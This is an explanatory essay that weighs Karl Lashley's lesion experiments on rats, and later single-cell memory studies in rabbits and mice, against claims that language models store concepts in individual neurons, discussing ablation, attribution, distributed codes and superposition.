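# Lashley's Lesion Experiments, Holographic Memory and the Search for Concepts in Single Artificial Neurons

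## The warning and the terms it uses

Karl Lashley was an American psychologist who, from the 1920s on, destroyed parts of rats' brains to find out where a learned habit is stored, but he never found the place. Later theorists proposed that the brain spreads each memory over a great many cells. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind language models and image classifiers, are now trying to find out, in a similar way, where a trained network stores its knowledge of cats or of Barack Obama. One of their main methods is to switch off part of the network and see what it can no longer do. Some writers see the older research as a warning to the newer field.

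The warning is against concluding from two findings that a network stores a concept in a single neuron. Neurons are the small computing units that make up the network, and a concept is anything a person can name, such as a city or a cat. The first finding is that the neuron responds strongly whenever the input involves the concept. The second is that removing the neuron makes the network worse at that concept and at little else.

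A recent case comes close to this pattern. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) gave language models short prompts about 200 popular subjects, including countries, cities and famous people. For each subject, they ranked the models' neurons by how strongly and consistently the neurons responded to the name. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Obama was number 10,941 in layer 2. When the researchers reversed and tripled its output, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 subjects, the top neuron passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues call these neurons "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

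Against the step from such results to storage, the warning runs as follows:

1. Lashley removed pieces of rats' brains and could not find a piece that held a particular memory.
2. He could not find it because brains store memories in a distributed way, each one across many cells, much as a hologram records every part of a scene all over the plate.
3. Trained networks also store what they learn in a distributed way.
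4. Tests that remove one neuron, or credit an output to one neuron, will therefore mislead anyone who wants to know where a network stores a concept.

Only the first step is an observation. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, large lesions (destroyed areas of brain tissue) hurt the rats' maze performance more than small ones, and memories seemed to belong to the whole cortex. The second step explains that result, and the explanation could be wrong even if the result is right. The third step applies the explanation to a different kind of object. The conclusion depends on what "distributed" means, and the word has several meanings.

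### Neurons, ablation and attribution

A network neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 6 − 1 = 5. A simple rule then turns the sum into the neuron's output, called its activation. One common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation here is 5. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation depends on the inputs. For inputs 0 and 1, the same neuron would have a sum of −1 and an activation of 0.

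Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, with more than ten thousand neurons in each. Yona and colleagues describe a neuron in a language model like this one as having two halves. One half detects a pattern in the numbers passing through the model, and the other adds its own pattern to those numbers, with a strength set by the activation.

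Ablation means switching off a neuron, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Suppose three neurons feed a score for "cat". Their activations are 3, 1 and 2, and the score weights them by 2, 1 and 0.5, which gives 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. Setting the first activation to zero lowers the score to 2. A milder method replaces the activation with the neuron's average over many inputs. If that average is 1, the score drops only to 4. The Obama neuron's activation was instead multiplied by −3, which is a much harsher change. In this example, it would turn the first activation into −9 and the score into −18 + 1 + 1 = −16. If the network's output collapses after such a change, that shows the neuron can strongly affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the network would fail if the neuron were absent.

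Attribution divides the credit for an output among the neurons without removing any of them. The simplest method multiplies each activation by its weight. In the example, the first neuron gets 6 of the 8 points, or 75 percent, and the other two get 12.5 percent each. Attribution and ablation to zero give the same result here because the score is a sum, but they can differ in a deep network, where later layers transform the result again.

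### Local, distributed and redundant codes

What either test reveals depends on how the network codes the concept. The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local code, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. In a redundant code, several units each carry the same information, so the network can lose one and still have that information. Three neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), are enough to show the difference.

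| Code | Cat | Car | City | Effect of removing neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | Cat disappears, car and city stay intact |
| Distributed | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | Cat and car both become ambiguous, city stays intact |
| Redundant | 1 1 1 | not coded | not coded | Cat stays intact |

In the local code the inference works: neuron 1 fires for cats, its loss abolishes cats, and it does stand for cats.

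For the distributed code, suppose the rest of the network recognises a concept by adding up the activity of its two neurons. A cat then scores 2 for "cat" and 1 each for "car" and "city". Without neuron 1, it scores 1 for "cat" and 1 for "city", a tie. A researcher who tests only cats and cities will find that neuron 1 fires for cats but not cities, and that removing it impairs recognition of cats but not cities. The researcher would wrongly conclude that it is a cat neuron, because half of its role is in representing cars, which were not tested. The same worry applies to the Obama neuron, which the published case study compares with Trump, because a good result on the controls cannot rule out a role in representing untested subjects.

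Neuron 1 in this code is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. Real networks contain such neurons. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes one in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Experiments on neurons of this type found that they respond only to cats and cars. If they were detecting a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, they should respond to snakes and ferrets too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is whatever inside the network represents a property of the input. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic.

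Redundancy produces the opposite mistake, because ablation can miss neurons that carry a concept. If the network reports a cat whenever at least two of the three neurons are on, removing any one of them changes nothing. Ablating them one at a time would therefore miss the concept, although all three carry it. An attribution method that shares credit equally would give each a third. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, thought a code of this kind could make something close to the grandmother cell plausible. He estimated that about 100,000 brain cells die each day, so a person with one cell per concept should lose some concepts at random every day. With three or five cells per concept, he estimated the chance of losing two of a concept's cells in a lifetime at about one in ten million.

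In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, Chris Olah (2023), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that "distributed" covers two different arrangements. Take four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen coloured shapes. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each. Eight are enough if each colour and each shape has its own neuron, so that a green square turns on "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition. Four are enough if every coloured shape gets an arbitrary on-off pattern, which is superposition at its maximum. Both of these codes spread the green square over several neurons. But under composition the "green" neuron does stand for green, and an ablation that shows this is correct. Single-neuron tests go wrong for the four-neuron code, where no neuron means anything alone. The warning therefore holds only if networks are distributed in this second way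 or are redundant.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Bill Benzon, who writes on literature and cognition, made the link to theories of brain memory in 2023, in an online discussion of Anthropic's paper "Towards Monosemanticity". Anthropic had trained a second network to break up the activity of polysemantic neurons into a larger number of features that were easier to interpret. Benzon (2023), in *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks*, replied that features belong to populations of neurons and that each neuron can take part in many populations. He added that the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, who held that perception and memory are holographic, had argued this about animal brains more than fifty years before. As an example, Benzon noted that 14 yes-or-no properties are enough to tell apart the 38 to 49 consonants and vowels of English.

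The illustration is good support for the claim that no single unit stands for the sound "b". It supports the warning less well, because each of the 14 properties has a clear meaning of its own. In Olah's terms this is composition, and testing the unit for a single property would give a correct answer.

Benzon goes further in *Are at least some large language models holographic memory*. He compares the 175 billion weights behind ChatGPT to a hologram, a superposition of all the texts the model learned from, and the user's prompt to the laser beam that retrieves an image. He first calls this "just a metaphor", then says he ultimately thinks it is more than one. He describes the post as quick notes, and it includes no experiment on a network that would distinguish a hologram from a less extreme kind of distributed storage.

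The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner make a more careful case, which doesn't depend on holograms, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They compare ablation with the study of brain lesions and explain why it has limits. If neurons are polysemantic and concepts are patterns over many of them, disabling one neuron disturbs everything it takes part in, so the results are hard to interpret. They do not conclude that the search is hopeless, because a researcher has far more control over a network than over a brain, and can edit a distributed pattern directly and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Others in the field share their doubts about neurons as units. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), neurons and other obvious parts of a network often don't correspond to meaningful roles.

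Some writers draw a more hopeful lesson from Lashley. ICLR Blogposts' *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* retells his failure to find the engram, the physical trace of a memory, then points out that neuroscientists have since labeled and reactivated the cells involved in particular memories. On this reading, Lashley's tools were too crude, and researchers should expect to find and edit memories in language models too.

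### Three claims of different strength

People disagree partly because the warning can mean that no single neuron holds a concept, that no small set of neurons does, or that nobody can locate the concept at all. Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others.

Besides suppressing entity cells, Yona and colleagues switched them on, which bears on the claim about single neurons. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, gave the model an average internal state for "some entity", and then switched on the neuron or neurons for the missing subject. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, a correct answer appeared among its top five guesses 63.3 percent of the time, against 1.8 percent with another subject's neuron. For most of the subjects where this worked, one neuron was enough. That is hard to reconcile with a flat denial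 that single neurons matter. But the average state also contributed to this result, and the effects were weaker in the other six models. Yona and colleagues call the neurons "access points", and a neuron that gives access to the facts about Obama need not contain them. Hinton and colleagues had similarly described a local unit in 1986 as a "handle" for attaching properties to a concept.

Distributed storage does not imply the claim about small sets, since a pattern over five neurons is already distributed. Feldman rejected both the single cell and the full hologram, in which every unit helps to code every concept, and favoured a compact code in between. ICLR Blogposts cites a 2023 experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues, who copied 0.01 percent of the weights from a model fine-tuned for a particular task into the original model and recovered more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance.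 This suggests that a small part of a model can be enough for a skill, though 0.01 percent of a hundred million weights is still ten thousand, and other small parts might have worked as well.

The strongest claim has some support in the classic theory. Hinton and colleagues held that nobody can point to the place where the memory of one item is stored, because each connection helps to store many patterns. But they limited this to what happens inside a module. They expected different modules to handle different kinds of content, and called the arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

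A newer result counts against the strongest claim even inside a module. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) took an image network trained on ten classes and calculated, layer by layer, which component of the weights serves a single class, such as cats. Roughly, the method uses directions, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons' activations. If cat images account for nine tenths of the squared activity along a direction, the method assigns nine tenths of the weights' effect along that direction to cats. Subtracting a class's component cut the network's accuracy on that class and left the other nine largely intact. The component runs through the weights of every layer, so Kwon and colleagues located the concept without finding a neuron or small set of neurons that holds it.

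## Lashley's lesion experiments on rats

Lashley found the region of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, that a simple visual habit depended on, but he could not narrow the location down further. He could not find any such region for the habit of running a maze.

### From trained rat to correlation

Lashley (1926), in *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, set out the method in full. The habit was to choose light over darkness. A rat faced two alleys, one with a small lamp and one unlit. It found food in the lit alley and got an electric shock in the dark one. Lashley then proceeded as follows:

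1. He gave each rat ten trials a day until it had gone three days, or thirty trials, without an error. Rats that reached this standard rarely slipped afterwards. Some that he gave 1,200 further trials averaged only seven errors.
2. After a week's rest he tested the rat again, to see how much it forgot without surgery. The average was 1.4 errors, so it forgot very little.
3. He put the rat under ether and burned away part of the cortex at the back of both hemispheres. He left the size and shape of the damage largely to chance, but tried to hit every part of this region in at least one rat.
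4. A week later he retrained the rat to the same standard and counted its errors. A rat that still had the habit needed no retraining. A rat that had lost it needed about as much as a beginner.
5. After the rat's death he cut the brain into thin sections, sketched the damage at intervals of a quarter of a millimetre, and transferred the sketches to a standard diagram of the rat's cortex. The damaged share of the diagram gave the size of the lesion, to within about 5 percent.

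The last step was arithmetic. Lashley ranked the rats by size of lesion and again by number of errors, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The formula for this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of rats and d is the difference between a rat's two ranks. Suppose five rats rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by lesion and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by errors. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

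Forty-nine rats went through this sequence. Another 48 had the surgery first and learned the habit afterwards. Comparing the two groups let Lashley distinguish the loss of an old memory from the loss of the ability to form a new one.

### A habit with a region but no centre

The rats that had learned the habit before surgery lost between 1.5 and 31.9 percent of their cortex. They made an average of 13.7 errors relearning it, about a third of the 41.8 they had made as beginners, and the correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.72. The rats that learned after surgery averaged 39.1 errors, slightly fewer than intact beginners, and the correlation was only 0.088. Lashley had already reported a similar contrast from smaller groups in *The relation of learning and retention to the extent of cerebral lesions*, with correlations of 0.864 for retention in 23 rats and 0.084 for learning in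 14.

So damage that could abolish the habit did not impair a rat's ability to learn it. Rats without the back third of their cortex learned to choose the light as fast as other rats, presumably using tissue elsewhere. But when a rat had learned with its brain intact, only damage to the occipital region, at the back, abolished the habit. The habit had survived earlier experiments in which Lashley destroyed the frontal, temporal and parietal areas one at a time. Lashley concluded that learning can happen anywhere, whereas "the mnemonic trace or engram has a definite localization". But he reported in a footnote that two rats with an intact occipital region also lost the habit after losing almost all the cortex in front of it. He said he needed more work to explain these cases.

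Lashley then looked for a centre inside the region by overlaying the lesion diagrams. Seven rats had made thirty or more errors, and the only tissue that all seven had lost was a patch on the upper surface of each hemisphere. But seven other rats had also lost that whole patch, and none of them made more than two errors. The lesions of the 21 rats that had made five errors or fewer together covered the entire region, except for one edge of the right hemisphere. So for almost any part of the region, at least one rat had lost it and kept the habit.

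This is good evidence against a single centre. It is also evidence against two centres that back each other up, because every rat that lost the habit would have lost both, so the damage shared by those rats would include both centres. It isn't evidence against many copies scattered evenly over the region.

Lashley considered several other explanations of the correlation:

- Larger operations might simply leave a rat in worse shock. But ten rats with two weeks to recover did no better overall than rats with similar lesions and one week. Large frontal operations, which were harder on the animals, did little to the habit.
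- There might be a threshold, with small lesions harmless and large ones ruinous. But when he split the rats into thirds by lesion size, the correlation was positive in every third (0.28, 0.59 and 0.59).
- The lesions might have made the rats partly blind. But blindness should have slowed the rats that learned after surgery just as much, and they learned at the normal rate.

The argument about blindness is incomplete, because a rat that learned with normal sight may find that the lights look different after surgery and have to learn their new appearance. A rat first trained after surgery has nothing to unlearn. Lashley saw none of the odd head postures he expected from a half-blind rat, but he could not check how the lights looked to the rats.

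A correlation of 0.72 also leaves a lot of variation unexplained. Two of the rats lost 15.2 and 15.8 percent of their cortex. The first made no errors after surgery, while the second made 39, nearly as many as the 40 it made when it first learned the habit.

### Mazes

In the brightness experiments, all the lesions were in one region. For his 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, Lashley made lesions in all parts of the cortex and had rats learn mazes. The correlation between lesion size and errors in learning was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for one with three and 0.30 for one with a single blind alley. For retention of a maze learned before surgery, the correlation was 0.51 with eight blind alleys and zero with one.

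Lashley thought that brain damage disproportionately impaired performance on complex tasks. The difficulty of the three mazes was in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for intact rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for injured rats. However, the mazes differed in layout as well as length, and every rat ran all three.

In 1933 Lashley tested the idea again with L. E. Wiley, a colleague at the University of Chicago, in a later part of the same series, *Studies of cerebral function in learning*. They used mazes with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys, all built on the same plan, and tested a different group of rats in each. In total they tested 127 injured rats and 60 intact ones. A machine recorded the errors, and whoever reconstructed a lesion did not know how that rat had performed. These were improvements on 1926, when Lashley had trained the rats himself, knowing roughly how much brain tissue he had removed.

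The effect of complexity disappeared. The ratios of difficulty were 1 : 3.0 : 3.9 : 5.5 for intact rats and 1 : 3.7 : 4.2 : 5.6 for injured ones. Lashley and Wiley suggested that the earlier result might have arisen because the mazes differed in kind, or because a few animals were very badly injured.

The effect of lesion size held up. Correlations with errors ran from 0.60 to 0.80 across the four mazes. All but two of the injured rats then learned a fifth maze, and for this one Lashley and Wiley fitted a curve,

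E = 38.39 e^(0.0698 L),

where E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex destroyed. The curve gives about 38 errors for an intact rat, 77 after a loss of 10 percent, 155 after 20 percent and 312 after 30 percent. Each further tenth of the cortex roughly doubles the errors. They found no threshold below which a lesion was harmless. Rats that had lost less than a tenth of their cortex already made about half as many errors again as intact rats.

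### When lesion size does not matter

Lashley and Wiley also collected 22 correlations from earlier studies, their own and other people's. Six were below 0.10, thirteen were above 0.50, and only three fell in between. A selection shows the pattern:

| Task | Damaged area | Measure | Correlation with lesion size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 8 blind alleys | All parts | Learning | 0.86 |
| Maze, 3 blind alleys | All parts | Learning | 0.65 |
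| Maze, 1 blind alley | All parts | Learning | 0.30 |
| Maze, 8 blind alleys | All parts | Retention | 0.51 |
| Maze, 1 blind alley | All parts | Retention | 0.00 |
| Light or dark | Visual | Retention | 0.72 |
| Light or dark | Visual | Learning | 0.08 |
| Response to a noise | Auditory | Retention | 0.61 |
| Visual acuity and patterns | Visual | Performance | 0.00 |

They took the gap between the clusters as evidence that the high values were real. If the true correlation were always zero and sampling error produced the other values, the values should be most common near zero and become rarer on either side.

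The low cluster is harder to interpret. A high correlation with lesion size is some evidence that a function is spread out, but a correlation near zero, taken alone, could mean either that the damaged area is not needed or that one small part of it is essential. Rats could learn to tell light from dark after a lesion of any size in the visual area, so size made no difference. Pattern vision, however, depended on a critical area, and a rat that kept enough of it could see patterns regardless of how much other tissue it had lost. Lashley did not compute a correlation for this task, but saw no sign of one in the data. His own method had therefore shown that pattern vision had a definite location in the traditional sense.

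### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley named two regularities in these results. Mass action is the principle that the efficiency of a whole complex function may be "reduced in proportion to the extent of brain injury" (quoted by W. W. Norton). Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part of a functional area to carry out functions the rat would otherwise lose when other parts of the area are destroyed. It applies only within the functional area, which was the back third of the cortex for the brightness habit and, Lashley thought, the whole cortex for the maze habit.

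Evidence for mass action does not by itself support equipotentiality. If destroying one percent of the cortex causes ten extra errors when the damage is in one area and five when it is in another, errors will still correlate strongly with lesion size, even though the two areas are not equivalent. To test equipotentiality, an experimenter has to compare lesions of equal size in different places.

In 1930 Lashley wrote that for the maze equal amounts of destruction caused equal loss, wherever they were. Three years later he was less sure. His first comparison had used few animals, and the lesions that he assigned to different areas overlapped a good deal. Lashley and Wiley therefore picked out 51 rats whose damage lay mostly in one of four fields of the cortex, and compared their errors on the fifth maze:

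| Field | Rats | Average lesion (% of cortex) | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 11 | 15.9 | 154 |
| Somesthetic (touch and body position) | 14 | 15.4 | 173 |
| Auditory | 13 | 16.0 | 92 |
| Visual | 13 | 15.9 | 157 |
| None (intact rats) | 60 | 0 | 33 |

Damage in any of the fields made the rats perform much worse. The motor, somesthetic and visual groups made similar numbers of errors, while the auditory group made only a little over half as many. Lesion size had almost no correlation with errors in the auditory group (0.07, compared with 0.66 in the motor group). But the groups were small and the animals varied enormously. Two rats that had each lost about 12 percent of their cortex, mostly in the visual field, made 20 and 347 errors. Lashley and Wiley called the data from this series, Lashley's largest, "inconclusive" on whether the parts of the cortex are exactly equivalent.

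### The argument against specialised cells

Lashley drew a much more general conclusion from such experiments. By 1926, he already regarded the idea of one memory per brain cell as abandoned. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930), he instead attacked the theory that a habit is a fixed path through particular cells, much as a telephone call runs along particular wires. He had three main arguments.

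The first was about perception. A rat that had learned to tell apart white figures on a black ground could still do so when Lashley swapped black and white or showed it only outlines. In many of these cases, the new figure stimulated none of the cells in the eye that had been active during learning. The second was about movement. A trained rat might gallop through a maze on one run and shuffle through it on the next, or roll through it if Lashley had injured its cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. It still took the correct path, so the memory could not be a fixed series of muscle movements.

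The third argument came from the lesions. Small lesions caused no lasting loss, larger ones disturbed many habits at once, and the amount of tissue destroyed mattered more than its location. Cutting the connections between areas also had surprisingly little effect. The most capable rat Lashley ever studied was one whose cortex he had divided along the length of each hemisphere. He compared the cortex to an electric sign, in which the same letters can move across different lamps.

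Lashley's arguments are strong against a fixed path from particular cells in the eye to particular muscles, but weaker against specialised cells in general. A cell deeper in the brain could respond to a triangle wherever it falls on the eye, and such a cell would fit everything that Lashley observed about perception. He had no recordings from single cells to show whether any like this existed. He also conceded that the cells for a habit might be specialised despite his lesion results, provided they were "widely and uniformly scattered".

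In his 1926 paper, Lashley wrote that he had once preferred to explain equipotentiality by a redundant code, in which enough duplicate paths survive a small lesion to do the job. He had come to doubt this because the rats chose an alley by comparing the two. When he lit both alleys, a trained rat often refused to enter either, so it was not just walking towards light. A comparison should require different parts of the cortex to work together, yet cuts in almost every direction across the visual region left the habit nearly intact. Lashley found it hard to see how the parts could cooperate without the connections he had cut, and he admitted that the evidence could not settle the matter.

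Memories stored as scattered copies or as overlapping patterns would both survive small lesions, so Lashley's experiments do not distinguish between the two. It therefore remains unclear which code to assume when applying the warning to single neurons.

Lashley gave his final view in a 1950 paper, "In Search of the Engram", which reviewed 33 years of work. Bruce's review, *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), picks out two conclusions, that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex rather than localised, and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. Lashley wrote, in a passage reproduced in New World Encyclopedia's *Karl Lashley*, that he had learned a good deal about "what and where the memory trace is not", and nothing directly about what it is. He sometimes felt that the evidence showed learning to be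 "just not possible". In his next sentence, included in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he allowed that learning does sometimes occur.

### Does a maze use many senses?

The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a maze is a poor test of equipotentiality, because a rat can find its way by several senses at once. Suppose that it uses sight, touch and the feel of its own movements, and that each depends on its own patch of cortex. If destroying any one patch adds 50 errors and destroying two adds 100, the experimenter will find that errors depend on the size of the lesion rather than its location, even though each patch does a job that none of the others can do.

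If Hunter was right, the maze habit is distributed only in the sense that Olah calls composition, where each of several parts makes a specific contribution. Lesion studies could then identify those contributions if the experimenter tested each sense separately.

Lashley had a good reply, at least for the senses themselves. He reported that blinding a trained rat did not affect its maze habit, but destroying the visual area abolished the habit, even in rats that had been blind while they learned it. Loss of sight could not explain why those rats lost the habit. Lashley and Wiley added that removing a sense affected maze learning only slightly compared with a lesion in the corresponding part of the cortex.

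That does not fully answer the objection, because the visual area might do some other specialised job in a maze, such as keeping track of direction, which a blind rat also needs. Lashley and Wiley considered a version of this idea in which different rats rely on different areas. This would explain why rats with nearly identical lesions performed so differently. They thought it possible but knew of no direct evidence for it.

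Hunter's objection is also weak against the brightness experiments. Lashley tested some of the rats for use of smell, sound or the lamp's heat, and found no sign that they used anything but light. The correlation of 0.72 came from a task with one relevant sense and lesions in one region.

### The parietal cortex

Thomas (1970), in *Mass function and equipotentiality*, made a more damaging criticism using Lashley's own 1929 data on how well rats remembered the maze with eight blind alleys. Lashley had trained each rat to ten perfect runs in a row, retested it after ten days, operated immediately, and retrained it after another ten days. He concluded that lesions below 10 percent caused no significant loss and that serious loss was rare below 15 percent. Later writers used 15 percent as a rule of thumb.

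Thomas sorted the rats by lesion size and compared their errors before and after surgery. Five rats with lesions of 9.7 to 11.0 percent did significantly worse afterwards. A lower threshold for impairment would be compatible with mass action, but all five lesions were in the parietal and occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain. Thomas then divided the rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9 percent by location. Five with parietal and occipital damage did worse after surgery, as did four with damage to the parietal cortex and other areas outside the occipital cortex. Four with little or no parietal or occipital damage showed no significant change.

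Some of Lashley's rats still made few errors after losing up to 31 percent of their cortex, and most of these rats had kept this parietal area. Lashley noticed that they shared some undamaged tissue, but dismissed the overlap because many rats that lost the habit had kept the same tissue. As Thomas pointed out, that only shows that damage elsewhere can also abolish the habit, so the parietal area could still matter more than the rest of the cortex.

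Groups of four and five rats, sorted decades after the experiment, are weak evidence. Thomas also noted that five rats with lesions below 5 percent in the same part of the brain had lost nothing, so the amount of damage must matter there too. But he later tested the idea on new animals. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, trained 22 rats on the same maze by Lashley's procedure. They removed parietal cortex from six rats, cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes from six, and the tip of the frontal lobes from five. The other five had only a sham operation.

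Parietal lesions of 5 to 10 percent made the rats significantly worse at the maze, but lesions of similar size at the frontal tip did not. This contradicts equipotentiality, which predicts that the location of a lesion shouldn't matter. The loss was small compared with what Lashley had seen with lesions above 15 percent, but Thomas and Weir concluded that textbooks should stop repeating his law uncritically, even for mazes.

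However, they did not find where the memory of the maze was stored. The rats with damage to the inner frontal surface also got worse, so at least two separate areas contributed to the habit. Probably no single part of the cortex holds the habit, as Lashley thought, but he was probably wrong that all parts contribute equally to it.

### How much localisation Lashley accepted

Lashley is often remembered for denying that functions have specific locations in the brain. New World Encyclopedia summarises his view as memory traces being "dispersed over the entire cortex". In *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, a recent history of Lashley's thought, Liggieri (2026) describes equipotentiality as the principle that every area of the cortex could serve as well as any other for learning and remembering.

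Lashley's own claims were more limited. In 1930 he called the specialisation of the cortex "an indisputable fact", in the same paper in which he attacked specialised cells. He placed functions on a scale from vision, where small injuries to the cortex cause definite, limited defects, to the rat's maze habit, in which he thought all parts of the cortex took an equal share. The visual area was essential for telling light from dark but was one part among many for the maze, so the same tissue could appear at both ends of the scale. Thomas, who criticised him on the maze data, agreed that Lashley did not deny localisation in rats or in people.

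This defence shows that Lashley did not hold the view attributed to him, but it also weakens the warning. His evidence shows that for some habits no small part of an area is indispensable, though the area itself may be quite specific. It does not show that memories have no location. Hinton and colleagues later expected much the same of networks. Even within an area, Lashley's evidence concerns pieces of tissue, not single cells, because the smallest lesion in his 1926 series destroyed 1.5 percent of the cortex. Experimenters have since located the traces of some memories with much finer tools.

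The evidence also comes from rats. In 1926 Lashley described such studies as a preliminary survey, and said that anyone who wanted to apply the results to primates would have to repeat the experiments on primates. He did not always follow this rule. Liggieri quotes a 1933 letter in which Robert Yerkes, who studied apes and had designed the box for the brightness experiments, told him to limit one of his claims to the rat until somebody had studied mice properly. Lashley agreed, and replied that he often caught himself generalising like this but sometimes missed it.

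## Brain experiments that target or record single cells

Lashley could only cut tissue away and see what the rat could no longer do. Later experimenters could also record from single cells, silence a small area for a few hours, kill selected cells and switch others on with light. With these methods they have found traces of particular memories, one of them in a region of about a cubic millimetre.

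The same methods are relevant to a stronger claim that Lashley made in 1950. In a passage that Feldman quotes, Lashley argued from the number of brain cells that every act of recall must involve millions of them, and that the brain has no large surplus to reserve for particular memories.

### A learned blink

Richard Thompson, a psychologist who once held Lashley's professorship at Harvard, studied a much simpler habit than running a maze. A rabbit hears a tone, and a quarter of a second later a puff of air hits its eye. After training, it closes the eye before the puff arrives. The reflex blink to the puff needs no learning, so it serves as a control. If a lesion abolishes the learned blink but spares the reflex, the rabbit must have lost something other than the ability to blink.

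Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, review a long series of experiments on rabbits trained to blink at a tone. The learned blink depended on the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum. Destroying the nucleus on the side of the trained eye abolished the learned blink but left the reflex intact, and up to eight months of retraining did not restore the habit. The rabbit could still learn to blink at the tone with the other eye, so it had not gone deaf. In an autobiographical essay, Thompson recalls that a lesion not much larger than a cubic millimetre was enough. Incomplete lesions left blinks that were weaker, rarer and later, so even here the loss depended on the amount of damage. Lashley's main series of lesions were all in the cerebral cortex, so they would have missed the nucleus.

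A lesion that abolishes a habit does not by itself show where the brain stores it. Destroying the red nucleus, a relay between the interpositus nucleus and the muscles, also abolished the learned blink. Thompson's group therefore silenced each area temporarily while training the rabbits. With the red nucleus silenced, the rabbits never blinked at the tone during training, but they did once the nucleus was working again, which showed that they had learned the habit. With the interpositus nucleus silenced, they learned nothing, and afterwards needed as much training as untrained rabbits. Thompson and Krupa point out that the interpositus nucleus could therefore either store the habit or provide an essential input to the store, but cannot merely carry the store's output.

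Recordings alone would have suggested the wrong location for the memory. Thompson's group found that activity in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each hemisphere, rose during training and had all the properties they expected of a memory trace. Yet rabbits without a hippocampus learned and kept the habit. They needed it only for a harder version, with a gap between the tone and the puff. Removing the hippocampus right after training abolished the harder habit, but removing it a month later had no effect. So a strong response, the first of the two findings that the warning is about, can occur in tissue that is not needed for the habit.

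Welsh and Harvey challenged the cerebellar result in 1989, reporting that the lesions also disturbed the reflex blink, which would suggest a problem with movement rather than memory. Thompson and Krupa replied that this study had not compared the same animals before and after surgery. When other experimenters did so, using a puff of air weak enough to make the reflex blink match the learned one, the lesion abolished only the learned blink. However, *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* cites later evidence that the nucleus helps to time and perform the learned blink but does not start it.

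### Killing and reactivating the cells of a memory

In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues removed a fear memory from mice by killing a minority of the cells in the lateral amygdala, an area that links sounds with danger. They used a virus to make these cells sensitive to diphtheria toxin and to give them extra CREB, a protein that switches on genes involved in lasting memories. According to *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*, earlier work found that cells with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to join a new memory trace.

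The mice learned that a tone meant a shock, and froze when they heard it. The team then gave them the toxin, which killed the chosen cells, and the mice lost their fear of the tone. Killing a similar number of random cells in the same area did not have this effect. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* discusses this result alongside an experiment by Yu Zhou and colleagues, who silenced such cells temporarily instead of killing them. Recall worsened during the silencing and later returned to normal.

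The experimenters picked the cells before the mice learned anything, so presumably many other cells in the area could have held the memory instead. After learning, the neighbouring cells could not replace them. Equipotentiality therefore seems to hold for forming this memory but not for keeping it. Lashley found a similar contrast in rats that learned to choose the light, though he compared whole regions.

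In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues did the reverse and brought a memory back. Their mice had a genetic switch that made active cells produce a light-sensitive protein, but only while the mice were off the drug doxycycline. The team withdrew the drug, gave the mice shocks in one box, and then resumed the drug. This tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that had been active during the shocks. The team later put the mice in a different, harmless box and shone blue light on those cells, and the mice froze. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014), a review of this work, describes how activating the cells of one memory during a new experience could link the two and create a false memory.

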